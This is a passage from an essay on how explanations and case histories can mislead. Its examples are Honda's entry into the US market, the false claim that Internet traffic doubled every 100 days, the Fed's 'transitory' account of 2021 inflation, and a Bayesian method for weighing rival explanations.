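Their explanation accounts for a refusal that looks odd in the accident story, where managers take whatever opportunity comes along. But the evidence for it is uneven. Kawashima and Kobayashi both said they hadn't wanted to depend on a large distributor, a reason they could have thought of without Fujisawa's example. The interviews contain no reason for demanding payment in advance, so on that point the argument relies more on the resemblance to Fujisawa's example. The two men were also recalling events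 from decades earlier, and they disagreed about whether Sears had also made Honda an offer.

### One company, many theories

Mair examined seven theoretical accounts of Honda, including BCG's and Pascale's. Other writers credited the company's skill with engines, its management of dealers, or how quickly it brought out new models. None of the seven discussed Honda's financial crises. The halo effect may explain this, since all the writers knew the company had succeeded.

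Mair also shows how an explanation can get simpler each time someone retells it. In the early 1980s, Yamaha tried to overtake Honda in the Japanese motorcycle market. Honda fought back, and within 18 months its share rose from 38% to 43% while Yamaha's fell from 37% to 23%. In 1985, BCG consultants explained that Honda had made massive price cuts, promoted heavily, given dealers more stock and introduced many new models. In 1990, when BCG was promoting speed as a competitive advantage, a new version of the explanation focused on the new models and mentioned the price cuts only in passing. A 1994 textbook cited the 1990 version and stated that Honda hadn't cut its prices.

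The economist Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Hondas big success*, thinks there is no true story of Honda and no point in arguing about it. He says that a company with a distinctive ability, innovative products and the right way to distribute them can do extremely well, whether it got there by planning or by luck. This may be enough for someone who wants to know why customers bought the motorcycles. It is less useful to a manager who has to decide how to enter a market next year, because each version implies different advice:

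| Explanation | What a manager should do | When this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planned volume | Price low, accept early losses and build volume before rivals do | Customers don't want the product, or a rival already has more volume |
| Accident and learning | Send trusted people with a small budget and several products, then follow demand | The company can't afford failed attempts |
| A product proven at home | Start with what already works, and update it before customers lose interest | The new market really is different |
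| Precedent | Send someone who knows how the boss makes decisions, and let them decide | The boss's old habits don't suit the new market |

Honda itself showed the danger of pursuing volume in 1954, when it ran into a financial crisis after investing heavily in growth without competitive products. The advice to experiment, as Goold described, works only for people who can survive being wrong, and the same limit applied to Weick's wrong map. A manager can use more than one row, however, for example by testing several products cheaply and building a large factory only after learning which one sells.

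### How a claim about one network became a claim about the Internet

UUNet was one of the largest providers of Internet *backbone*, the long-distance links between local networks. In the late 1990s, two of its leaders, Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore, often spoke of a doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Odlyzko (2010) explained in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, that they mostly meant the capacity of UUNet's own network.

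Capacity is how much data a network could carry, while traffic is how much it does carry. A furniture firm that doubles its warehouse space doesn't necessarily double its sales. One company's growth also doesn't show how fast the whole industry is growing. In a 1998 talk, Sidgmore said fairly explicitly that UUNet was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When an engineer in the audience asked about the growth of traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and apparently neither noticed, though both were industry insiders.

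The US Department of Commerce gave the claim official backing in April 1998. Its report *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues) stated as fact in the introduction that Internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The second chapter attributed the figure to UUNet as an estimate of all Internet traffic, although the claim had originally been about what one company was building.

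Most people never saw the attribution. The Associated Press reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". A month later, Curt (1998) observed in the newspaper column *Internet Info for Real People* that quotations from the report had spread quickly through the media and that this "one-liner stuck".

Careful readers could have found reasons for doubt in the same government report. Between July 1996 and July 1997, the number of computers connected to the Internet rose by about 50%, and the number of registered domain names rose 2.7-fold. Traffic could still have grown 12-fold, but only if each computer handled about eight times as much. But the report also described Amazon's sales growing ninefold in a year and Cisco's online sales growing even faster, so the claim about traffic didn't look strange in comparison.

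The claim then appeared in forecasts for investors. In late 2000, James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He said this proved that the supply of optical fibre in the United States couldn't possibly meet demand within the next few years. If he had been right, companies like Level 3 would have run very little risk of building too much.

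### The arithmetic

If something doubles every 100 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/100) in *t* days. In one year this is 2^3.65, or about 12.5. The difference between this and doubling once a year quickly becomes enormous:

| Time | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 158 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | about 25,000 times | 16 times |

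In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko tested the similar claim that traffic doubled every three months. The Internet's American backbone carried about 15 terabytes (15 trillion bytes) a month at the end of 1994. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million by the end of 2000. Even with 500 million people online, each would have had to use about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people still had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

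### What Coffman and Odlyzko found

Six months after the government report, Coffman and Odlyzko published a much lower estimate in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. The companies that ran the networks did not release their figures, so the two researchers had to work from incomplete data.

One fragment was the traffic through the large public exchange points where networks passed data to each other, about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. They estimated that half of all backbone traffic never left a single company's network, and that 40% of the other half went through private connections. That left 30% for the public exchanges, so total traffic was about 1,200 ÷ 0.3 = 4,000 terabytes a month.

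To check this figure, they calculated how much data people used at home. About 20 million accounts, each connected for 25 hours a month at an average of 5,000 bits per second, would generate roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total should have been at least 2,000 terabytes. The two methods don't agree closely, but both give a figure in the low thousands.

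The next table uses Odlyzko's estimates, from *Internet growth myths*, of American backbone traffic each December. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| Year | Estimated terabytes a month | If doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
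| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, someone who trusted the claim would have overestimated traffic more than a thousandfold. The estimates are rough, but even a twofold error would not change this conclusion.

The table also shows why the claim was believable. Traffic doubled about once a year in the early 1990s, then grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, doubling roughly every 110 days. In 1997 it went back to doubling about once a year, but people were still repeating the claim in 1998.

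Even UUNet's capacity can't have grown at such a rate for long. O'Dell said it had to grow eightfold every year. In 2001, UUNet had about 250,000 miles of a certain type of high-speed line, or the equivalent. Six years of eightfold growth is a factor of about 262,000, so the company would have started with less than one mile at the end of 1994. (Odlyzko's slides give an eighth of a mile, apparently because he counted seven years of growth.)

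### Why the better figures didn't win

Odlyzko lists several consultancies, including Ovum and Probe Research, that, like Coffman and him, estimated growth closer to a doubling each year. None of them could prove it. Traffic figures for the backbone were public while the National Science Foundation funded it, until the end of 1994, but the private companies that took over didn't release them. CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet, says the true growth rate took five years to become clear, through indirect evidence such as equipment sales.

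Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate came with assumptions and a wide margin of error, while the rival claim was a single number that seemed to have government backing. Graeber and colleagues found that people usually forget statistics faster than stories, but this number was short and was itself a story about demand growing so fast that nobody could keep up.

People also kept finding evidence that seemed to confirm the claim. In 1998, the British academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Within a week, it announced that afternoon use was already close to the new limit, which it took as a sign of suppressed demand. Odlyzko calls the announcement misleading, and longer records are evidence against the idea that any new capacity would fill up. When the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its badly congested transatlantic link later that year, traffic rose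 briefly and then returned to its usual growth of about 88% a year.

Some claims about Internet growth conflicted with statistics on the speaker's own organization's website. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". Odlyzko read the exchange's published statistics as showing that doubling took about twice that long.

Odlyzko (2010) blames gullibility for mistaken beliefs about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years. He argues that many business and technology leaders lost the ability to do simple arithmetic, or even to tell 2 from 10. The confused exchange between Sidgmore and the engineer supports this. But Crowe's company stood to benefit if investors expected a shortage of fibre, and people have less reason to check a number that helps them. Executives could have been gullible, self-interested or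 both, and their public statements aren't enough to tell which.

Experts still disagreed in 2001 about how fast traffic was growing. According to a guide by Caslon, the Internet pioneer Larry Roberts believed growth had recently reached a factor of four a year, while Vint Cerf, another pioneer, thought 80–100% a year was more likely. Even Roberts's figure was less than a third of the factor of 12.5 implied by doubling every 100 days, but an investor could easily have taken the disagreement to mean that nobody knew.

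### What the claim cost, and what else caused the crash

Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* dates the telecoms crash to 2000, when investors realised that the capacity companies had built or were building greatly exceeded the traffic. On the Swiss link, for example, capacity grew about 100-fold (165% a year) between May 1996 and February 2001, while traffic grew about 20-fold (88% a year). Some of the extra capacity was useful, because a mostly idle link responds faster, which users like. These figures also come from a single academic link, so they don't show how much fibre was unused in the United States.

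A mistaken growth rate is especially dangerous for companies that build with borrowed money. Suppose a company has eight times as much capacity as its customers need. Demand will catch up in 300 days if it doubles every 100 days, but if it doubles once a year, the company will have to keep paying interest for three years before the capacity is fully used.

Yet there could have been a glut even if everyone had known the true growth rate. Doubling every year was still much faster than the growth of traffic on traditional telephone networks, which was about 10% a year, and it would have justified a lot of building. Suppose five companies all forecast demand correctly, and each builds enough to serve 40% of it. Together they will have twice the capacity the market needs. Cheap finance makes this more likely because it lets all five build.

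Fraud was a separate problem. WorldCom, which owned UUNet, went bankrupt in 2002 after revealing that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. A correct forecast of Internet traffic wouldn't have prevented the fraud. But the false profits it reported may have encouraged investors to put money into other networks, so the fraud and the overbuilding could have made each other worse.

It is therefore uncertain how much of the damage the claim itself caused. Odlyzko thinks it "surely" helped inflate the share prices of optical networking companies, and may have done the same for technology shares in general. This is a reasonable judgment, but he didn't measure the effect. He calculated that growth at the claimed pace from 1994 would have required more than 600,000 high-capacity coast-to-coast links by the end of 2000, far more than all the existing fibre could carry. Nobody came close to building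 that much. Investors seem to have used the number as a reason not to worry about building too much, rather than to work out how much to build.

The claim also led some engineers to expect a permanent shortage of capacity, so they worked on complicated ways to ration it when adding more was often simpler and cheaper. Odlyzko grants that the claim had some benefit, because it made people realise that the old ways of planning networks no longer worked. They would have learned the same thing from the true growth rate.

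### What a case history can and cannot establish

A case history can prove that something is possible. If Kawashima's account is accurate, a company can enter a foreign market successfully without a detailed plan. A case history can also establish the order of events. Honda's famous advertisements can't have started the rise in Super Cub sales, because they came afterwards. With good records, it can also show how a claim changed as people repeated it, for example by comparing what UUNet's leaders said with what the Commerce Department published.

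But Honda's history, like the books about excellent companies, leaves out the companies that tried the same thing and failed, so it can't show how often companies succeed without a plan. Interviewing more people from Honda wouldn't fix this, even if they were all honest.

A single history also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Honda might have sold as many Super Cubs if its larger motorcycles had never broken down, since the small ones were already a success in Japan. Telecoms companies might have built nearly as much fibre if the Commerce Department had published the right growth rate. Researchers can improve such guesses by looking for close comparisons, such as network companies whose managers rejected the 100-day figure. If those companies built just as much as the others, the claim probably mattered less than competition and cheap money.

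## The "transitory" account of US inflation in 2021

In the spring of 2021, prices in the United States began rising much faster than usual. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, attributed this to people travelling and shopping again after the pandemic while factories and ports still couldn't keep up. It expected inflation to fade by itself once supply recovered. This implied that the Fed should wait, because higher interest rates would put people out of work to solve a problem that was about to go away.

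Dozens of forecasters recorded their probabilities for inflation in advance, whereas Honda's managers left none to check. The Fed's staff later reviewed their own mistakes, and economists surveyed the public while prices were still rising.

Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, trace the "transitory" account through the Fed's official statements. In April 2021, its rate-setting committee wrote that inflation had risen, "largely reflecting transitory factors". In November it changed this to factors "expected to be transitory", and in December it dropped the word. In March 2022 it acknowledged "broader price pressures" and began raising rates. The statements did not specify when the transitory factors would end, so nobody could say exactly when the account had failed.

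### Why the story was believable

The early evidence fitted the transitory account well. Three members of the Fed's staff, Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), report in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019* that vehicles and travel accounted for more than 70% of the acceleration in prices between March and June 2021. Neither the computer chip shortage holding back car production nor the rebound in travel prices from their pandemic lows seemed likely to last.

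The labour market also looked weak. Unemployment was 6.1% in March 2021, and the Fed's policymakers thought it could settle at about 4% without causing inflation. They were also trying not to repeat what many of them saw as a mistake in 2015, when they raised rates because unemployment had fallen to 5% and they expected inflation to follow. Unemployment then fell to 3.7%, but inflation stayed below their 2% target. Eggertsson and Kohn argue that this experience shaped the Fed's 2020 strategy. Under that strategy, the Fed promised to keep rates near zero until employment had reached its maximum, even if inflation was already above the target.

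Policymakers could also have had good reason to act on the story without being sure of it. Suppose raising rates by mistake does three times as much harm as waiting by mistake. If *p* is the probability that inflation will fade by itself, waiting is the better choice when

3 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 25%. Eggertsson and Kohn use a more formal version of this argument to suggest why the Fed may have paid more attention to signs of a weak labour market than to signs of a tight one. But the argument depends on getting the costs right, and they think waiting was more expensive than the Fed expected, partly because it then had to raise rates so abruptly.

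### The forecasts and the outcome

The forecasts here are for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy because their prices swing so much. They compare prices in the last quarter of 2021 with those in the last quarter of 2020. The private forecast comes from the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), and Doing More Today (2021) reported the policymakers' forecast.

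| When | Who | Core inflation in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Fed staff | 2.2% |
| May 2021 | Median of 36 private forecasters | 2.3% |
| June 2021 | Median of Fed policymakers | 3.0% |
| July 2021 | Fed staff (for the year to December) | 3.1% |
| October 2021 | Fed staff | 4.0% |
| Early 2022 | Outcome | 4.6% |

The outcome is the average of three monthly figures for core inflation from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2022): 4.2% in the year to October, 4.7% in the year to November and 4.9% in the year to December. FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE) Excluding Food and Energy (chain-type price index)*, a revised series from February 2026, gives 3.6% for 2021. That figure compares average prices over the whole of 2021 with the whole of 2020, so it includes the months before the surge and makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

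The private forecasters were also far too confident. According to the full tables in the Philadelphia Fed's *Faster Pace of Economic Rebound with Stronger Labor Markets* (2021), their average probability that core inflation would be 4% or more was 0.48% for 2021 and 0.18% for 2022. Core inflation exceeded 4% in 2021, and by November 2022 the median forecaster expected 4.8% for that year.

The forecasters' average probability of 0.5% looks too low even without hindsight. Suppose a forecaster in May 2021 saw only a 10% chance that excess demand was driving prices, and a 20% chance that inflation would reach 4% if it was. That forecaster should have put the chance of 4% inflation at 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% or more, four times the average. The forecasters seem to have made the same mistake as Tetlock's experts, who calculated the odds as if their own view was certain to be right. The surprises themselves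 are weaker evidence of bad calibration, since events with a 0.5% chance do happen, and high inflation in one year makes it more likely in the next.

Almost everyone else missed the surge too. In a 2022 essay in Financial Advisor, the Harvard economist Jason Furman lists the International Monetary Fund, the Congressional Budget Office, the Biden administration, the bond market and many conservative economists among those who missed it.

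### What the Fed's staff knew, and when

In March 2021 the staff expected Congress to pass another large spending package, the economy to grow by 6.5% that year, and unemployment to drop below 3% by the end of 2022. The economy actually grew by 5.7%, so they expected a bigger boom than the one that came, but they thought it would leave inflation at around 2%. They took demand's effect on prices into account but thought it was weak, because it had been weak since the mid-1990s.

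Inflation slowed over the summer, which seemed to prove them right. Core prices rose by about 0.55% a month from April to June (6.8% a year), then by 0.25% a month from July to September (3% a year). The staff saw this as generally good news, although they attributed part of the slowdown to the Delta variant, which had held back the recovery. In October they thought the worst was over, but inflation then rose again, to 0.45% a month, and spread to many more kinds of goods and services.

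The Delta variant showed how flexible the transitory story had become. In his essay, Furman points out that Fed Chair Jerome Powell and others first blamed inflation on a very rapid reopening, then blamed Delta for slowing the reopening. Furman doubts that both can be right. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a wave of infections could raise prices by closing ports or lower them by keeping customers at home. But if either a fast or a slow reopening can explain inflation, almost any news fits the story.

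Peneva and colleagues found that even with the actual values of variables such as oil prices, import prices and unemployment, the staff's usual model would have predicted only a small part of the rise in inflation. The main problem was that the model left out other factors, including shortages of parts and workers and the possibility that prices respond much more strongly when the economy is running at its limits.

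The review doesn't sort these errors into avoidable and unavoidable ones, but its evidence allows a rough division. Nobody could have been expected to forecast the Omicron variant or to have good data on reopening an economy after a pandemic. Three other errors look more avoidable:

- **The worst case was too mild.** In March 2021 the staff described an alternative scenario with much stronger inflationary pressure, but in that scenario total inflation was still only 2.4% at the end of 2022. It was actually 6%.
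- **They were slow to learn from repeated misses.** From spring 2021 until late 2022, their forecasts were consistently too low because they kept expecting the causes of inflation to fade over the following year. They began making larger changes to their methods only around the end of 2021.
- **They were slow to recognise how tight the labour market was.** There were more vacancies than unemployed people from May 2021, and that month Robert Kaplan, the head of the Dallas Fed, warned that workers were already scarce.

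The last error probably mattered less than it seems. When the staff replaced the usual measure in their model with the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people, the model's prediction for 2021 rose by only 0.15 percentage points, while their March forecast had missed by 2.4 points. The ratio would have helped more if the staff had also believed that a very tight labour market has an unusually strong effect on prices.

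The staff eventually improved their forecasts by making them less simple. They had assumed that price jumps in particular industries would cancel out, so they had forecast inflation a year or more ahead mainly from a few broad causes. Now they forecast goods, housing and other services separately, using evidence such as port congestion and rents on new leases. Peneva and colleagues still can't say how much each cause contributed. They were reviewing their own department's work, which might make them more forgiving, but they are blunt about how long the errors lasted.

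### Excess demand and its rivals

The main rival explanation was that the government and the Fed had put too much money into the economy. In early 2021, before Congress passed the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan, former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers warned that it would increase spending by about three times the expected shortfall in output. If people try to buy much more than an economy can produce, prices will rise.

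Furman makes a similar argument with a different calculation. Federal support in 2021 came to $2.5 trillion, or 11% of the economy. A simple model would have predicted that this would push output 2–5% above pre-pandemic estimates of what the economy could sustain. Furman thinks factories and offices couldn't have expanded that much within months, especially with fewer people working, so much of the extra spending had to go into higher prices.

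Furman (2023) tested a popular version of the supply story in a later presentation, *Inflation*. In this version, people afraid of infection bought exercise bikes instead of going to the gym, and manufacturers couldn't make enough bikes. But American spending on goods jumped in early 2021, after the government sent out cheques and while infections were falling. Several other countries had more lockdowns that year without such a jump. This is good evidence that fear of infection was not the main cause of the extra demand for goods.

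Furman also compared the economy in early 2023 with a forecast from January 2020. Total spending and prices were both 8% higher than forecast, while the quantity of goods and services produced was 0.7% lower. Supply problems alone would have raised prices and reduced the amount people bought, but total spending wouldn't have needed to grow so much. Still, inflation rose in many other countries too, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up food and energy prices. Furman accepts that bad luck explains much of the rise in those prices, and blames demand mainly for core inflation.

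In 2023, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Fed, and the economist Olivier Blanchard proposed a statistical model that divides inflation among several causes, including food and energy prices, shortages and a tight labour market. According to Furman, they found that the labour market had little to do with inflation in 2021, which seems to count against excess demand. But he argues that the model can't show what caused the shortages. If everyone wants a new car at once, cars will be scarce even if the factories are working normally.

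Furman illustrates this with a deliberately absurd plan to give every household $1 million. The kind of standard model he criticises would predict that output would rise by 412%, unemployment would fall to zero and inflation would reach just 2.6%. In reality, shops would sell out and prices would soar. Bernanke and Blanchard measure shortages by how often people search Google for the word "shortage", so their model would attribute the inflation to shortages, even though the payments had caused it.

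People would search for "shortage" whether demand or closed factories caused the shortages of 2021, so the search data fit both explanations. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as Furman's comparison with other countries.

Eggertsson and Kohn put more blame on the Fed's 2020 strategy, which delayed rate increases. They think acting earlier would have reduced inflation somewhat but not prevented it. They also warn that their account gives the strategy too much weight by design, because they set out to study it.

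Peneva and colleagues conclude that large and lasting reductions in supply met a surge in demand. They say it "seems too bold" to attribute all or most of the inflation to one factor, or to be very confident about how much each factor contributed. The causes all appeared together, so their effects can't be separated using this one unusual episode.

### The recession that didn't come

The excess-demand story seemed to imply that the Fed would have to make people spend less, and that some of them would lose their jobs as a result. One widely cited estimate is that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.34 points. At that rate, lowering inflation by 4.5 points through the labour market alone would take about 13 points more unemployment (4.5 ÷ 0.34).

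Few people expected anything that bad, but many expected a recession in 2023. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) put the chance that the economy would shrink at between 43.5% and 49.4% for each quarter of 2023, and the median forecaster expected unemployment to rise to 4.4%. A separate survey of 51 forecasters predicted a mild recession followed by a recovery, according to CFO Dive. Economists surveyed by the financial website Bankrate put the chance of a recession at 64% on average, and one was certain of it. The Spokesman-Review (2023) suggested that they agreed so closely because the Fed had caused a recession the last time it fought such high inflation.

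The economy grew in every quarter of 2023. If the quarters were independent, the forecasts collected by the Philadelphia Fed would imply only an 8% chance of this (0.528 × 0.506 × 0.539 × 0.565). But recessions usually last for more than one quarter, so the forecasters might have thought the chance was as high as 50%. They were less wrong than in 2021, when they had almost ruled out what happened. Even so, the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) reported that they now saw a lower risk of a downturn in that quarter but a higher risk in the first three quarters of 2024.

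The Fed's staff did much better this time. In July 2022, they thought supply would recover and people would keep trusting the Fed to control inflation in the long run, so they forecast that total inflation would fall by 4.9 percentage points by the end of 2024 while unemployment rose by 0.8 points. Inflation fell by about 4.5 points and unemployment rose by 0.5. The "transitory" story left out too much to predict how high inflation would go, but part of it helped predict how inflation would come down.

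This isn't enough to vindicate the story, which held that inflation would fade without higher interest rates. The Fed raised rates sharply, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Inflation also took a long time to fade. On FRED's annual figures, core inflation was 5.3% in 2022, 4.2% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and 2.8% in 2025, which was still above the Fed's target.

Supporters of the excess-demand story can also argue that when workers are very scarce, a small rise or fall in demand may move prices a lot. Employers can then respond to falling demand by advertising fewer jobs instead of firing people, so inflation can drop without much unemployment. This is plausible, but few people relied on it in their forecasts. In May 2023, Furman wrote that "we all agree" a soft landing to 2% inflation was unlikely. He was right that inflation wouldn't soon return to 2%, but the landing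 was much softer than most forecasters had expected.

The Fed has since forecast another temporary rise in inflation. In June 2026, Fed policymakers expected total inflation of 3.6% for that year, 2.3% in 2027 and 2.0% in 2028 (FRED, *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Personal Consumption Expenditures Inflation Rate*). Chapman University (2026) links the rise to conflict in the Middle East and higher gasoline prices. But the policymakers also raised their 2026 forecast for core inflation, which excludes gasoline, from 2.5% in December 2025 to 3.3% in June 2026.

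### How the public explained inflation

Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, surveyed more than 10,000 American households and over 100 academic economists between November 2021 and June 2022. They asked them to explain in their own words why inflation had risen, and research assistants turned the answers into causal diagrams. Two assistants coded each answer in the descriptive surveys, and when one found a particular cause, the other did too 88% of the time.

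Households' diagrams were simpler. They contained an average of 2.5 causes, compared with 3.3 for experts, and about a third of households gave vague explanations that often had a single cause, such as the pandemic or bad government. But the two groups differed more in which causes they mentioned:

| Cause mentioned in November 2021 | Households | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supply problem | 57% | 90% |
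| At least one source of extra demand | 32% | 84% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Loose monetary policy, such as low interest rates | 5% | 38% |
| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Companies raising prices out of greed | 8% | 0% |

Among people who mentioned supply or demand at all, 77% of experts mentioned both, compared with 34% of households. The experts' mix of supply and demand explanations is close to what the Fed's staff concluded years later. But the experts were explaining a rise in inflation that had already happened, so their answers don't show that they would have predicted it.

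Households' explanations also depended on their politics and on the news. Republicans were 38 percentage points more likely than Democrats to blame government mismanagement, while Democrats were 26 points more likely to mention the pandemic. The share of households that mentioned energy rose from 12% in January 2022 to 28% in March, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

People who told different stories also made different forecasts. Those who blamed government mismanagement expected inflation over the next year to be 1.2 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Those who blamed supply chains expected it to be half a point higher over the next year but no different in five years, so many of them seem to have thought the problem would pass. The stories may have shaped the forecasts, or people who were already pessimistic may have preferred certain stories.

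### Giving people a different story

To find out which, Andre and colleagues ran experiments, randomly assigning the stories people read. In April 2022, some of 2,397 participants read that inflation had risen because people were spending money they had saved during lockdowns. Others read that the energy crisis was to blame, and a control group read neither explanation. The researchers included real quotations from experts in the explanations but said nothing about how long either cause would last.

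People who read about the savings expected inflation of about 7.6% over the next year, compared with 8.3% in the control group. The difference was almost as large a day later. The energy story did not change the average forecast, perhaps because many people were already thinking about energy prices.

Both stories made people more confident that they understood why inflation had risen. The rise had several causes and each story described only one, so at least some of this confidence was probably unjustified.

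In June 2022, after the Fed had started raising rates, the researchers gave 1,069 people either the energy story or one that blamed the Fed's earlier low rates. Those who read about low rates expected inflation to be 0.4 percentage points lower than those who read about energy did. This makes sense, because most people in a separate survey knew that the Fed had abandoned its low-rate policy. If low rates had caused the inflation, it should now ease.

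Another experiment tested whether a story changes how people interpret later news. Nearly 1,000 people first read that either government spending or the energy crisis had caused inflation. They then saw a real expert forecast that government spending would rise by 6% over the next year, or another that it would fall by 4%. Whichever story they had read, people who saw the higher forecast expected the government to spend more. But they drew different conclusions from it:

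| Story people read first | Effect of the higher spending forecast on expected inflation |
|---|---|
| Government spending caused inflation | 1.8 points higher |
| The energy crisis caused inflation | 0.3 points higher, which could be chance |

Two people can accept the same new fact and then disagree more than before, without either ignoring evidence. A forecast of government spending is not very relevant to someone who thinks energy caused the inflation. Giving both people more data may not settle their disagreement unless they also discuss which causes of inflation the data relate to.

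The effects on expectations were modest compared with forecasts of around 8%, and the researchers followed people for only a day. About one in ten participants guessed what the experiments were testing, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. The experiments also don't show that people went on to change their spending, saving or wage demands.

Central bankers know far more about inflation than these participants did, but something similar may have happened at the Fed in March 2021. That month's minutes record that the American Rescue Plan was considerably larger than the staff had assumed in January. According to Eggertsson and Kohn, the larger package didn't seem to meaningfully change the Fed's outlook or its explanation of inflation.

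## Weighing rival explanations against the same evidence

In the inflation experiments, people who had read different stories drew different conclusions from the same spending forecast because each judged it using only one explanation. An old remedy is to keep several explanations in mind and compare how well each accounts for the same facts.

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended weighing rival explanations against the same evidence. He argued that people love their own explanations the way parents love their children. They linger over facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't, until the explanation seems proven. Calling it provisional doesn't help, because they are only "lovingly tentative" about it.

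Chamberlin thought two other remedies had failed. Some scientists had tried to stop theorising and just collect facts, which left them with facts that meant nothing. Others used a theory only as a guide to where to look, but it easily turned back into a favourite. So he told investigators to adopt every reasonable explanation at the start, since the parent of a whole family is less likely to dote on one child. (Some parents do have favourites, so the comparison only goes so far.)

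Chamberlin also thought that comparing rival explanations would help people notice causes that act together. Some geologists in his day said the basins of the Great Lakes were old river valleys with blocked outlets, some said glaciers had dug them out, and others said the earth's crust had bent downwards. He thought there was good evidence for all three, and that the task was to find out how much each had contributed. A geologist who stopped after finding signs of ice would have missed the other two causes. Chamberlin's students still preferred the single explanation that glaciers had dug the basins.

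Elliott and Brook (2007) argue in *Revisiting Chamberlin* that people often forget or misrepresent the core of Chamberlin's message. It is easy to turn his method into a contest that one explanation must win, but such a contest would not have helped explain the Great Lakes.

### Making the rival strong

Comparing a favoured explanation with a rival is a poor test if nobody has tried to make the rival convincing. At the furniture firm, the sales director might list "some deliveries were late" as the alternative to blaming the competitor's price, then dismiss it because deliveries are always a bit late. The warehouse manager could make a much better case, perhaps that the firm cut its warehouse staff in January, the number of orders arriving more than two weeks late tripled by March, and the affected customers stopped ordering. But the manager may not volunteer an explanation that makes the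 warehouse look bad, so somebody has to ask for it.

There is some evidence that a critical partner helps. In *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, people played cards to discover a hidden rule, and those with a critical partner found it more than twice as often. In one experiment, telling people to look for evidence against their own ideas worked about as well as the partner. Barron and Fries's persuaders also exaggerated a little less when they faced a rival story that fitted well.

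The rival explanation then has to account for the same evidence as the favourite. The price story explains the timing, because the competitor cut its price in March and sales fell in April. The delivery story can explain the timing too, through the January staff cuts. If the sales team also heard customers mention the lower price, the warehouse manager should explain why they would mention it if they left because their desks arrived late.

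Finally, the managers need a prediction on which the two stories differ. Suppose the competitor doesn't sell in the north, but the firm supplies northern shops from the same warehouse as all the others. Northern sales should have held up if customers left because of the competitor's price, but fallen as well if they left because of late deliveries.

### The sales example in numbers

Before looking at the northern figures, the managers think there is a 70% chance that the competitor's price explains the fall in sales (story A) and a 30% chance that the firm's own supply failures do (story B). They assume for now that only one story can be right.

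The fall in total sales can't help them choose. Suppose it had a probability of 0.8 under either story. The new probability of A is

0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.7

which is where it started. The managers may have spent weeks staring at the fall in sales, and it fits the price story very well, but it fits the other story equally well.

*Diagnostic evidence* is much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals. The northern figures, which show that sales fell by the same percentage there as elsewhere, are diagnostic. The managers judge that this had a probability of 0.6 if B is true but only 0.1 if A is true, since under A northern sales would have had to fall for some unrelated reason.

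| Story | Chance before | Probability of an equal fall in the north | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the competitor's price | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 28% |
| B: our supply failures | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 72% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.25. One fact has cut the favourite story's chance from 70% to 28%.

The result depends on the ratio between 0.1 and 0.6, and the managers guessed both numbers. If they learned that every furniture maker in the north had a bad spring, they might raise the 0.1 to 0.3, and the probability of A would then be 54%. They should therefore find out how other northern firms did before they rely on the calculation.

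They also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose the accountant and the northern sales manager each report the equal fall, and someone treats the two reports as separate evidence. The probability of A would drop again, from 28% to 6%, although nobody has learned anything new.

### Adding "both causes"

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that the price and the late deliveries both drove customers away, which is the flaw Chamberlin warned about. Suppose the managers start again, giving this possibility a 30% chance and dividing the other 70% between the two single causes in the same proportions as before.

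If both causes were at work, sales should have fallen further where the competitor sells, so an equal fall is less probable than if late deliveries were the only cause. It is still more probable than if price were the only cause, because the price may have had only a small effect. The managers settle on a probability of 0.3.

| Explanation | Chance before | Probability of an equal fall in the north | Product | Chance after |
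|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | 49% | 0.1 | 0.049 | 18% |
| Supply failures alone | 21% | 0.6 | 0.126 | 48% |
| Both | 30% | 0.3 | 0.090 | 34% |

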